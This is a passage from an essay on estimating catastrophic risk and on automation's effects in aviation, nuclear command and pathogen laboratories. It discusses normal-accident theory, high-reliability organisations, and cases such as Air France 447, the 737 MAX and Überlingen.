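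Whether survival counts as evidence of low risk depends on whether a person may treat their own existence as something that might not have happened. Philosophers still disagree about this, and NunoSempere thought selection effects were a reason to raise Wildeford's estimate. Treating survival as evidence seems more natural here, because people in 1949 could have made a prediction about 2026 that we can now check.

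Near-miss ratios from other fields also suggest that the absence of nuclear war would be unsurprising even without a selection effect. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses in the field of global risks* collects industrial estimates of how many near misses occur for each accident. They range from 50 to 3,000, and the essay puts the average in the hundreds. The Future of Life Institute describes a study of 60 historical incidents that could have led to nuclear war. If one such incident in 100 ends in war, the chance of 60 incidents without a war is 55%, and at one in 300 it is 82%. But these ratios come from transport and industry, and nobody knows whether a nuclear false alarm leaves as many safeguards in place as a near miss in a factory.

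### Why the average past loss misleads

Past averages can also be badly wrong about how much harm to expect if losses have a heavy tail.

A standard model of such losses is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is 1 unit, the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is

P(X > x) = 1 / x^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The average loss is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. If α is 1.1, half of all accidents cause a loss of less than 1.9 units, but the average loss is 11 units, and the worst 1% of accidents cause about two-thirds of the total loss.

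Suppose a field has had 50 accidents of this kind. There is a 60% chance that none of them belongs to the worst 1%. If none does, the expected average of the 50 is near 3.8 units, about a third of the true figure. Even if every accident is counted correctly, the record is too short to include the ones that matter most, which is usual in a heavy-tailed field. Overestimates are rarer but larger, since one huge loss can push the average far above the true value.

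The factory leak in Lanzhou, which began in 2019, raised the average for laboratory infections about eightfold. An analyst working in 2018 would have calculated the lower figure from sound data with correct arithmetic. A pandemic would infect far more people than the Lanzhou leak did. Past averages are a reasonable guide for aviation accidents because the number of seats on a plane limits how many people one accident can kill.

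The average past loss from accidental nuclear war is zero. But if such a war would kill 100 million people and had an annual probability of 0.02%, the bottom of Barrett and colleagues' main range, the expected loss would be 20,000 deaths a year, about fifty times the number of people who died on board airliners in 2025. The actual number would be zero in nearly every year, but the expected number would still be the right one for deciding how much to spend on better safeguards.

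### What testing cannot establish

Testing alone cannot make up for a short record when the required reliability is very high. The design limit for an airliner is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion test hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an airliner meets this limit, which is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. If an average flight lasts two hours, the world's airlines would take almost forty years to fly that many hours.

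In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this problem for NASA using a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. One copy of the software would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and ten thousand copies running side by side would still need 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini addressed the same problem that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international safety standard from 2010 recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

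Butler and Finelli examined two apparent solutions. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs, and a system that runs once a second fails about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the probability of failure could be as high as 1% an hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs.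 The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

A longer test might not expose such a common-cause failure. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of continuous testing has only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. Engineers could observe a hundred years without one, conclude that the versions were independent, and overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

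Butler and Finelli did find one kind of system that testers can check to this standard, a program that rarely receives inputs in service but can process each one quickly. If it receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, it needs only about 16 days of testing. Engineers could test a program that judges missile warnings in this way, since serious warnings are rare and millions of them could be simulated overnight. But the result would hold only if the simulated warnings resembled the real ones, and engineers can fail to foresee a cause of false warnings, as the designers of the Greenland radar did with echoes from the moon.

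## Why some dangerous systems fail rarely

If neither testing nor the past record can confirm that a catastrophe is very unlikely, confidence has to come partly from understanding why the system rarely fails. American social scientists have argued about this since the 1980s. The sociologist Charles Perrow held that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with studies of organisations that did dangerous work every day and rarely had a disaster.

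### Normal accidents

Perrow's theory grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of a reactor core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one failure alone, but together the failures produced correct yet misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

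Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts systems by two properties. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, a fault in the later stage can disrupt the earlier one. Perrow calls an assembly line linear because a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

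A system has *tight coupling* when its parts have little slack between them. The steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, so one failure quickly causes the next. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it gives way, everyone can see what is happening, though they may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can take back a bad decision.

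Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small failures will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone understands it. He called this a *normal accident*, or system accident. By "normal" he meant that the possibility is built into the design, not that such accidents are common. Most accidents are simpler failures of a part, a person or a procedure, and he considered those preventable.

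Careful design may not be enough to prevent accidents, because parts can fail together in more combinations than anyone can examine. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and about 3.9 million possible groups of four. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless. Adding ten safeguards increases the number of parts by 10% and the number of groups of four by 47%.

Backups can also make people more willing to take risks, and a safeguard can even cause an accident directly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

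Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems that are both complex and tightly coupled and could kill hundreds of people at once. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or simplify the design. They can limit the harm without knowing what will cause it, for example by equipping a ship with lifeboats.

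Perrow argued that catastrophes are rare because they require several conditions to coincide. A toxic gas release, for example, becomes a catastrophe only if the wind is right, people live close by and they get no warning. In 1984 a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential, none of which became a catastrophe. The American record therefore depended a good deal on circumstances outside the plants. Even after 17 such releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one will be a catastrophe could be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

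### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the Berkeley group, picked three activities that seemed to contradict Perrow: flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control, and electricity grid operations. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), they followed two carriers, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They watched the work and talked to sailors of every rank.

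Aircraft carriers operate reliably even though almost the whole crew changes every forty months and half the officers leave each year. Researchers came to think that this turnover helped, because constant training kept people from growing complacent. When the Navy shortened one ship's training by two weeks to save money, the risks to crew and equipment visibly rose.

During flight operations the crew largely set rank aside. The most junior sailor on deck could halt all flights without asking anyone, and officers did not punish the sailor if the halt turned out to be unnecessary.

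Carrier landings relied on overlapping checks. Cables across the deck catch a hook on the aircraft, and four engines below deck have to be set for the aircraft's weight. The cable can pull the hook out if the setting is too heavy, and the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea if it is too light. Separate teams set the engines by hand, while up to a dozen people around the ship listened for anything out of the ordinary.

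By April 1987 aircraft had landed 250,000 times on one of the carriers, the *Enterprise*. Those landings took about a million settings, and there was no record of a wrong setting that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven errors that serious in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at one in a million settings. At that rate a ship has a 37% chance of getting through a million settings without such an error, so the *Enterprise* may have been no better than the rest of the fleet. Crews also kept no record of wrong settings they corrected in time, so these figures don't show whether they seldom made mistakes or made many and caught them.

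Air traffic controllers, by contrast, kept aircraft at fixed distances, such as five miles, that left a wide margin for error. Few controllers quit, and their equipment seldom changed. Karl Weick, who studied how people in organisations think, later worked with colleagues to summarise the school's findings as a set of habits. These included dwelling on failure, distrusting simple explanations and leaving a decision to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

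It is less clear that the habits caused the good records. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the researchers chose organisations because they were safe. The study would have left out any organisation with the same habits and a bad record. Perrow complained that accident investigators make the reverse error when they blame conditions at the plant that failed without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

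Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. This standard is low, because airlines would easily meet it if they crashed once in every 10,000 flights, which would mean more than ten crashes a day.

The cases were also unusually favourable. The carriers were operating in peacetime and could postpone flights in bad weather. Flight operations are only part of a carrier's work, and *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the units originally studied did not necessarily represent their wider organisations. Air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and left enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Its safety therefore supports Perrow's advice to loosen coupling more than it refutes his theory.

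Leveson and colleagues accept that one organisation has truly put safety first, a US Navy programme that keeps submarines from flooding. In the programme's first 45 years, the Navy lost no submarine to hull failure. But the programme's narrow aim hardly ever conflicts with the submarine's mission, whereas safety conflicts more often with the goals of a company that has a deadline.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

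In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories against formerly secret archives on American nuclear operations. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since the nuclear forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and there had been no accidental detonation or war. If the Berkeley school was right, the archives should have contained evidence of backups that worked and organisations that learned from near misses. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post on the debate, lists both among the practices the school recommends.

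Sagan looked at the Cuban missile crisis, the bomber crash at Thule and the false alarms, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted them better. The Thule bomber was a backup, flying there to keep watch on the early-warning radar. If one of its bombs had exploded, the explosion could have looked like the attack the bomber was there to confirm. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on the same research, gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safe nuclear organisations can be. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and members' narrow interests limit learning from accidents.

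The point about interests was Sagan's main addition to the theory. A department that has to defend its own performance will find it harder to see what is wrong with it. This fits what happened after the false alarm of November 1979, when the defence secretary gave assurances that further alarms soon undercut.

Leveson and colleagues answer that Sagan's near misses can support either theory. Something stopped each one from becoming an accident, and a reader may credit luck or good defences. Air crashes pose the same problem, since each crash seems to support Perrow's theory while the falling crash rate seems to support the Berkeley group's.

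Perrow's theory is especially hard to refute because any accident can be called inevitable, and the absence of one can be explained by saying that accidents are rare and one has not happened yet. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems to be complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had accidents, a "possible circularity" that he saw no way to avoid. The theory also covers few of the disasters that made it famous. Perrow did not count Bhopal as a normal accident. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow 2012) also excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, because a normal accident happens when everyone is trying hard to be safe. At Fukushima, the power company had ignored warnings of a tsunami.

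Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, adds that the theory's concepts are poorly defined, and that attempts to extend it with ideas about power and interest groups replace it instead. The second criticism weakens Sagan's result as evidence for the theory. If the Air Force failed to learn because officers were protecting their careers, the same failure could occur in a simple, loosely coupled organisation.

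When the theory does make predictions, the results are mixed. Perrow classed aircraft, nuclear weapons and missile warning as complex and tightly coupled systems, yet they have had few disasters, while mining, which he rated as much less complex, has had many. He could reply that most mining accidents are not system accidents. It is harder to defend his encyclopedia entry, written soon after 2000, in which he expected the growth of air travel to guarantee "catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025, only one of which killed hundreds of people. On the other hand, Perrow cites a study of chemical plants that measured complexity and coupling directly and supported his theory. Measuring a system's design before looking at its accidents avoids the circularity, but few researchers have done it.

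### How organisations drift towards an accident

Neither theory explains well why a careful organisation becomes less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings, one of them a backup, sealed each joint in its booster rockets. The design did not allow for hot gas damaging the rings, but this had happened on earlier flights. Each shuttle still returned, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk.

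Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule. According to Leveson and colleagues, the backup ring made things worse because it persuaded the decision-makers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the first ring failed. When the first ring failed, it caused the second to fail too. NASA later grew used to foam falling off the fuel tank during launch, until a piece fatally damaged the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

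People can wrongly take a near miss as evidence that a system is safe. Before the 2025 collision over Washington, there were thousands of close passes around the airport, and each may have made the next look more ordinary. Officials reasoned in much the same way in 1974, when they put off changes to older nuclear weapons because none had yet detonated by accident.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. She asks which limits on the system's behaviour would have kept it safe and why nothing enforced them, rather than which part broke. A system can be unsafe even when every part works reliably. For example, the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed because its legs, as expected, produced a brief false signal when they unfolded. The software followed its specification, took the signal to mean that the craft had landed,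 and shut down the engines.

In this approach, a person or computer controlling a process needs an accurate picture of its state and feedback to keep that picture accurate. Many accidents begin when the picture no longer matches the actual state. In November 1979, the warning system lacked a limit to keep test data off the live display, and feedback from the sensors showed that the warning was false. Engineers can use the approach to find specific things to fix, but it is no easier to refute than Perrow's, since almost any accident looks like inadequate control afterwards.

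### Why the three records differ

These ideas suggest conditions under which people can learn from small failures before a large one. Aviation meets more of these conditions than nuclear command or pathogen research does.

| | Commercial aviation | Nuclear command | Pathogen laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often small failures occur | Constantly, across almost 39 million flights a year | About 143 low-level US missile alarms a year in 1977–1983, at most two of them serious | Handling errors daily; in Canada, 53 to 68 confirmed exposures per 1,000 licences a year |
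| How far one failure can spread | One or two aircraft and the people below | From one false warning to a nuclear war | Usually one person; no fixed limit if the pathogen is contagious |
| Whether failures are disclosed and investigated | A treaty requires investigation, though many final reports never appear | Mostly secret; the United States releases files decades later | Few countries require reports; Canada does |
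| Whether operators share the victims' risk | Pilots do; controllers and mechanics do not | Yes, but they would also suffer if they ignored a real attack | Workers face infection first; outsiders bear most of an epidemic |
| Whether there is time to correct an error | Seconds or minutes in flight, but often weeks or months before the same fault causes a crash | Minutes | Often days, if someone notices the infection |

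Nuclear command, pathogen research and aviation differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which condition matters most. Comparisons within one field are better evidence. Airlines in Africa and North Asia face the same limit on deaths per crash, and their pilots have the same stake in landing safely, yet their accident rates differ fifty-fold. Those two conditions alone therefore cannot be enough to make flying safe.

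Coupling between systems matters as much as coupling inside them. An airliner in flight is tightly coupled, but it has almost no connection to other airliners, so one crash doesn't cause others. Perrow noticed something similar after the date change in 2000, when many computers failed but the failures did not spread. He had expected the world to be more tightly coupled. In nuclear command, enemy countries' systems are connected because an alert in one country can set off an alert in the other. Laboratory accidents can spread through the pathogen itself, so a torn glove is a minor event with anthrax but potentially a very serious one with SARS, which spreads from person to person.

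The fields differ most clearly in disclosure, which is also the condition governments could change most easily. Perrow thought that many preventable accidents keep happening because investigators have an interest in the result and blame the operators, which spares managers and designers an expensive overhaul. Aviation's rules against apportioning blame address this problem directly. In most countries, laboratory workers have no such protection and may lose their careers if they report a needlestick injury. No outside board investigates missile warning centres as one does airlines.

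Sharing the risk of a crash probably matters less than people assume. It gives pilots a strong reason not to be reckless, but it does little to prevent misunderstandings. The captain at Tenerife had the same reason to be careful, and he still took off without clearance. Sharing the risk might have more effect on the people who decide how much to spend on safety, but they are rarely on board. Perrow described how risk becomes "socialized" when the public pays for accidents and the owners keep the savings.

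Having time to correct an error helps only if there is something safe to do in that time. Leveson and colleagues point out that a junior sailor on a carrier may stop a landing but not order one. An aircraft that does not land can usually go round again. A laboratory worker who suspects a leak can nearly always stop work with little harm. Pilots can break off a landing too, although at busy airports this has brought some close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An officer who sees a missile warning can safely do nothing only if the warning is false, and he may have to decide before he can find out whether it is.

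## What earlier automation did to expert judgement

Long before modern AI, engineers automated parts of the work that pilots, air traffic controllers and missile crews had done by hand. Aviation has the best data on the results because older and newer cockpits have been in service at the same time for decades.

### What automation gained

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts airliners into four generations by the automation in the cockpit.

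| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (to about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 (to about 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Screens and computers that track the route | 0.14 (to 2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that block dangerous control inputs | 0.04 (to 2025) |

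The fall from the top row to the bottom overstates the effect of automation, because much else improved over the same period. Crew training and radio wording changed after Tenerife, and companies began to look for hazards before they caused accidents. Airbus attributes a notable part of the improvement to training, regulation and safety culture.

Generations 3 and 4 make a fairer comparison because both rates cover the same ten years. The rates imply roughly 20 fatal accidents for generation 3 and six for generation 4 in a similar number of flights, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But Airbus does not adjust for which airlines fly the newer jets or where, and it built the aircraft that made 79% of generation 4 flights. It also counts the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as generation 3 and, like Boeing, leaves out the 787 that crashed at Ahmedabad. If the two fatal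 MAX crashes and the Ahmedabad crash were counted in generation 4, its rate would still be about half that of generation 3.

The kinds of accident that declined most are further evidence that the technology mattered. Computers in generation 4 jets stop pilots from pitching or banking too far, and these jets have a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than generation 3 jets. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, generation 4 jets have had no such accidents in the last decade.

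Early ground-proximity alarms measured only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. Later versions compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. The rate at which crews flew working aircraft into the ground fell 87% from generation 2 to generation 3 aircraft, which Airbus credits to these later alarms and better navigation displays. Some of that fall must have other causes, since many generation 2 flights took place before any alarm was compulsory.

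Collision-avoidance systems exchange signals with nearby aircraft and calculate whether their paths will cross. If so, the systems instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Mid-air collisions between airliners were already so rare that most estimates of the benefit come from simulated encounters. The systems give no such instructions close to the ground, so the crew of the jet in the January 2025 collision over Washington heard only a general warning of traffic, about 20 seconds before impact.

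### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what the people who remained could lose from these gains. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and power stations, whose designers often regarded operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. The designers automated whatever they could specify and left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

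Taking over from an automated system is hard for an operator who has only been watching it. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes over, so he needs more skill than usual. He also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. In plants under manual control, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so.

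Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions in real time. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

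In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge thought the first automated plants depended on skills that their operators had learned by hand and that later operators would never acquire. Her remedies included a period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail in obvious ways. Her final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

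Automation can reduce the total number of accidents even if it erodes crews' skills. Suppose crews face 1,000 emergencies a year and mishandle 1% of them, causing ten accidents. Automation then handles 950 of the emergencies, and the crews, now out of practice, mishandle 4% of the other 50. Accidents fall from ten to two. The total would return to ten only if crews mishandled one in five of the emergencies left to them. This calculation leaves out emergencies caused by the automation itself, which occurred on the 737 MAX.

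Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data. The accidents people most often cite to support it are a biased sample, because nobody investigates the flights on which a crew took over and landed safely. These accidents can still show how a handover to the crew fails.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall (when the wings lose most of their lift). The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

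The pilots noticed at once that they had lost their speed readings, which came back within about a minute. According to the French accident investigators, the crew never recognised the stall, although an alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The alarm stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computer rejected the data as invalid. It started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The captain returned from his rest break about a minute and a half into the emergency and could not work out what was happening either.

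Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The cockpit also had no display of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have shown the stall directly. This is very close to what Bainbridge described, because a rare problem passed from the automation, at night, to people who had never practised handling it. But other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and recovered, so the emergency was survivable, and the misleading alarm probably made recovery harder.

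### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to stalling while a pilot was flying by hand. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air flight 610 was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it more than 20 times before passing control to his co-pilot. Soon afterwards, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

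The manuals for flight 610's pilots did not mention MCAS. The day before the flight, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used. Some critics concluded that better pilots would have saved flight 610.

The second crash weakens that view. By March 2019 Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to use the same switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

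The main missing safeguard was a comparison between the two sensors, which Boeing added afterwards along with a limit on how often MCAS could act. Boeing had counted on the pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that its simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Loss of skill explains little here, since the pilots were already flying by hand. The crashes better fit another of Bainbridge's points, that designers' errors are a major source of trouble.

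After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

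The controller noticed late that the two aircraft were on a collision course, and told the Russian crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb, while the DHL crew's system instructed them to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller's instruction. Both aircraft descended, and all 71 people on them died.

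The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed their onboard systems. The controller's instructions alone could also have kept them apart, but they contradicted the systems' instructions, and the conflict led to the collision. The controller did not know what the systems had told the crews, because they did not send their instructions to the ground. There was also no clear worldwide rule about which instructions crews should obey. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 after a similar contradiction, and Japan had asked ICAO to settle the question, but ICAO did so only after Überlingen. Fading skill had little to do with this accident.

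### The Patriot missiles

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify targets, and in one mode fire at them, without an operator's decision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the computer classified it as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified it as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 crew fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to their aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

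The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and believed an anti-radiation missile was heading for them. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery also lacked its own link to the wider network, which might have shown the crew that the aircraft was friendly. British investigators criticised the computer's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, had reasons to doubt his satellites and was not in a position to fire a missile himself.

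The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. An operator who approved whatever the computer displayed would have added almost no protection. Bainbridge had already called checking a faster computer in real time "an impossible task".

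### How much skill people lose

Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were somewhat rusty, but most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

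*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found a clearer loss of manual skill. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who may make only a few landings a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. However, the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of flying with automation. An imprecise approach is also much less serious than a crash. On Air France 447, the crew's greater failure was in diagnosis, the kind of skill that had declined more in the 747 simulator study.

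The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the screen, and it was on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

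The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and concentrated less without it.

Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take other patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, so the doctors were busier and were seeing a different mix of patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than without it in the autumn. That difference could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Detection of advanced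 adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. In the trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The figures below are the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

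| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Chance could explain each group's change from the first phase to the last. Only the less experienced doctors benefited from the AI while they had it.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop. If so, the Polish doctors had lost concentration more than skill, and a hospital whose AI broke down would be most at risk in the first days. The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses, since it ignored growths under 5 mm and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI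 and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for deskilling.

### Airliners with fewer pilots

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots on long flights. A later step would be to have only one pilot for the whole flight. American and European rules still require two pilots on large airliners. In 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concluded that one-pilot cruising in today's cockpits could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two.

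The evidence came partly from flight simulators. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes one trial in which a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. In another study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no monitoring equipment that could detect this as reliably as a pilot. People can also think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, and the pilot at the controls cannot leave to use the toilet for two hours or more.

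These findings do not show that one-pilot cruising is dangerous. The simulator trial of pilots who had just woken found no effect on crew performance, but few pilots took part, and manufacturers had not disclosed details of the systems that would support a lone pilot. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further than EASA and argues that automation cannot replace a pilot without compromising safety. Both IFALPA and the manufacturers have an interest in the outcome, because it affects pilots' jobs and aircraft sales.

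EASA has shifted its rule-making to better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and will reconsider smaller crews only if that technology proves beneficial there. In 2026 it agreed with the FAA to introduce automated cockpit systems faster, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026). Testing new automation with both pilots present would produce evidence before anyone removes the safeguard of a second pilot, although it cannot show how a pilot behaves alone.

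Effective 29 September 2026, the FAA withdrew permission for single pilots to fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two, citing "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026) lists improper simulator training and faulty tests among the violations. Over 18 years, these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents about twice as often as similar Citations certified for one. Because both groups had a lone pilot, the difference reflects the aircraft, training and supervision, not the safety benefit of a second pilot.

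## Where AI now does expert work in these three fields

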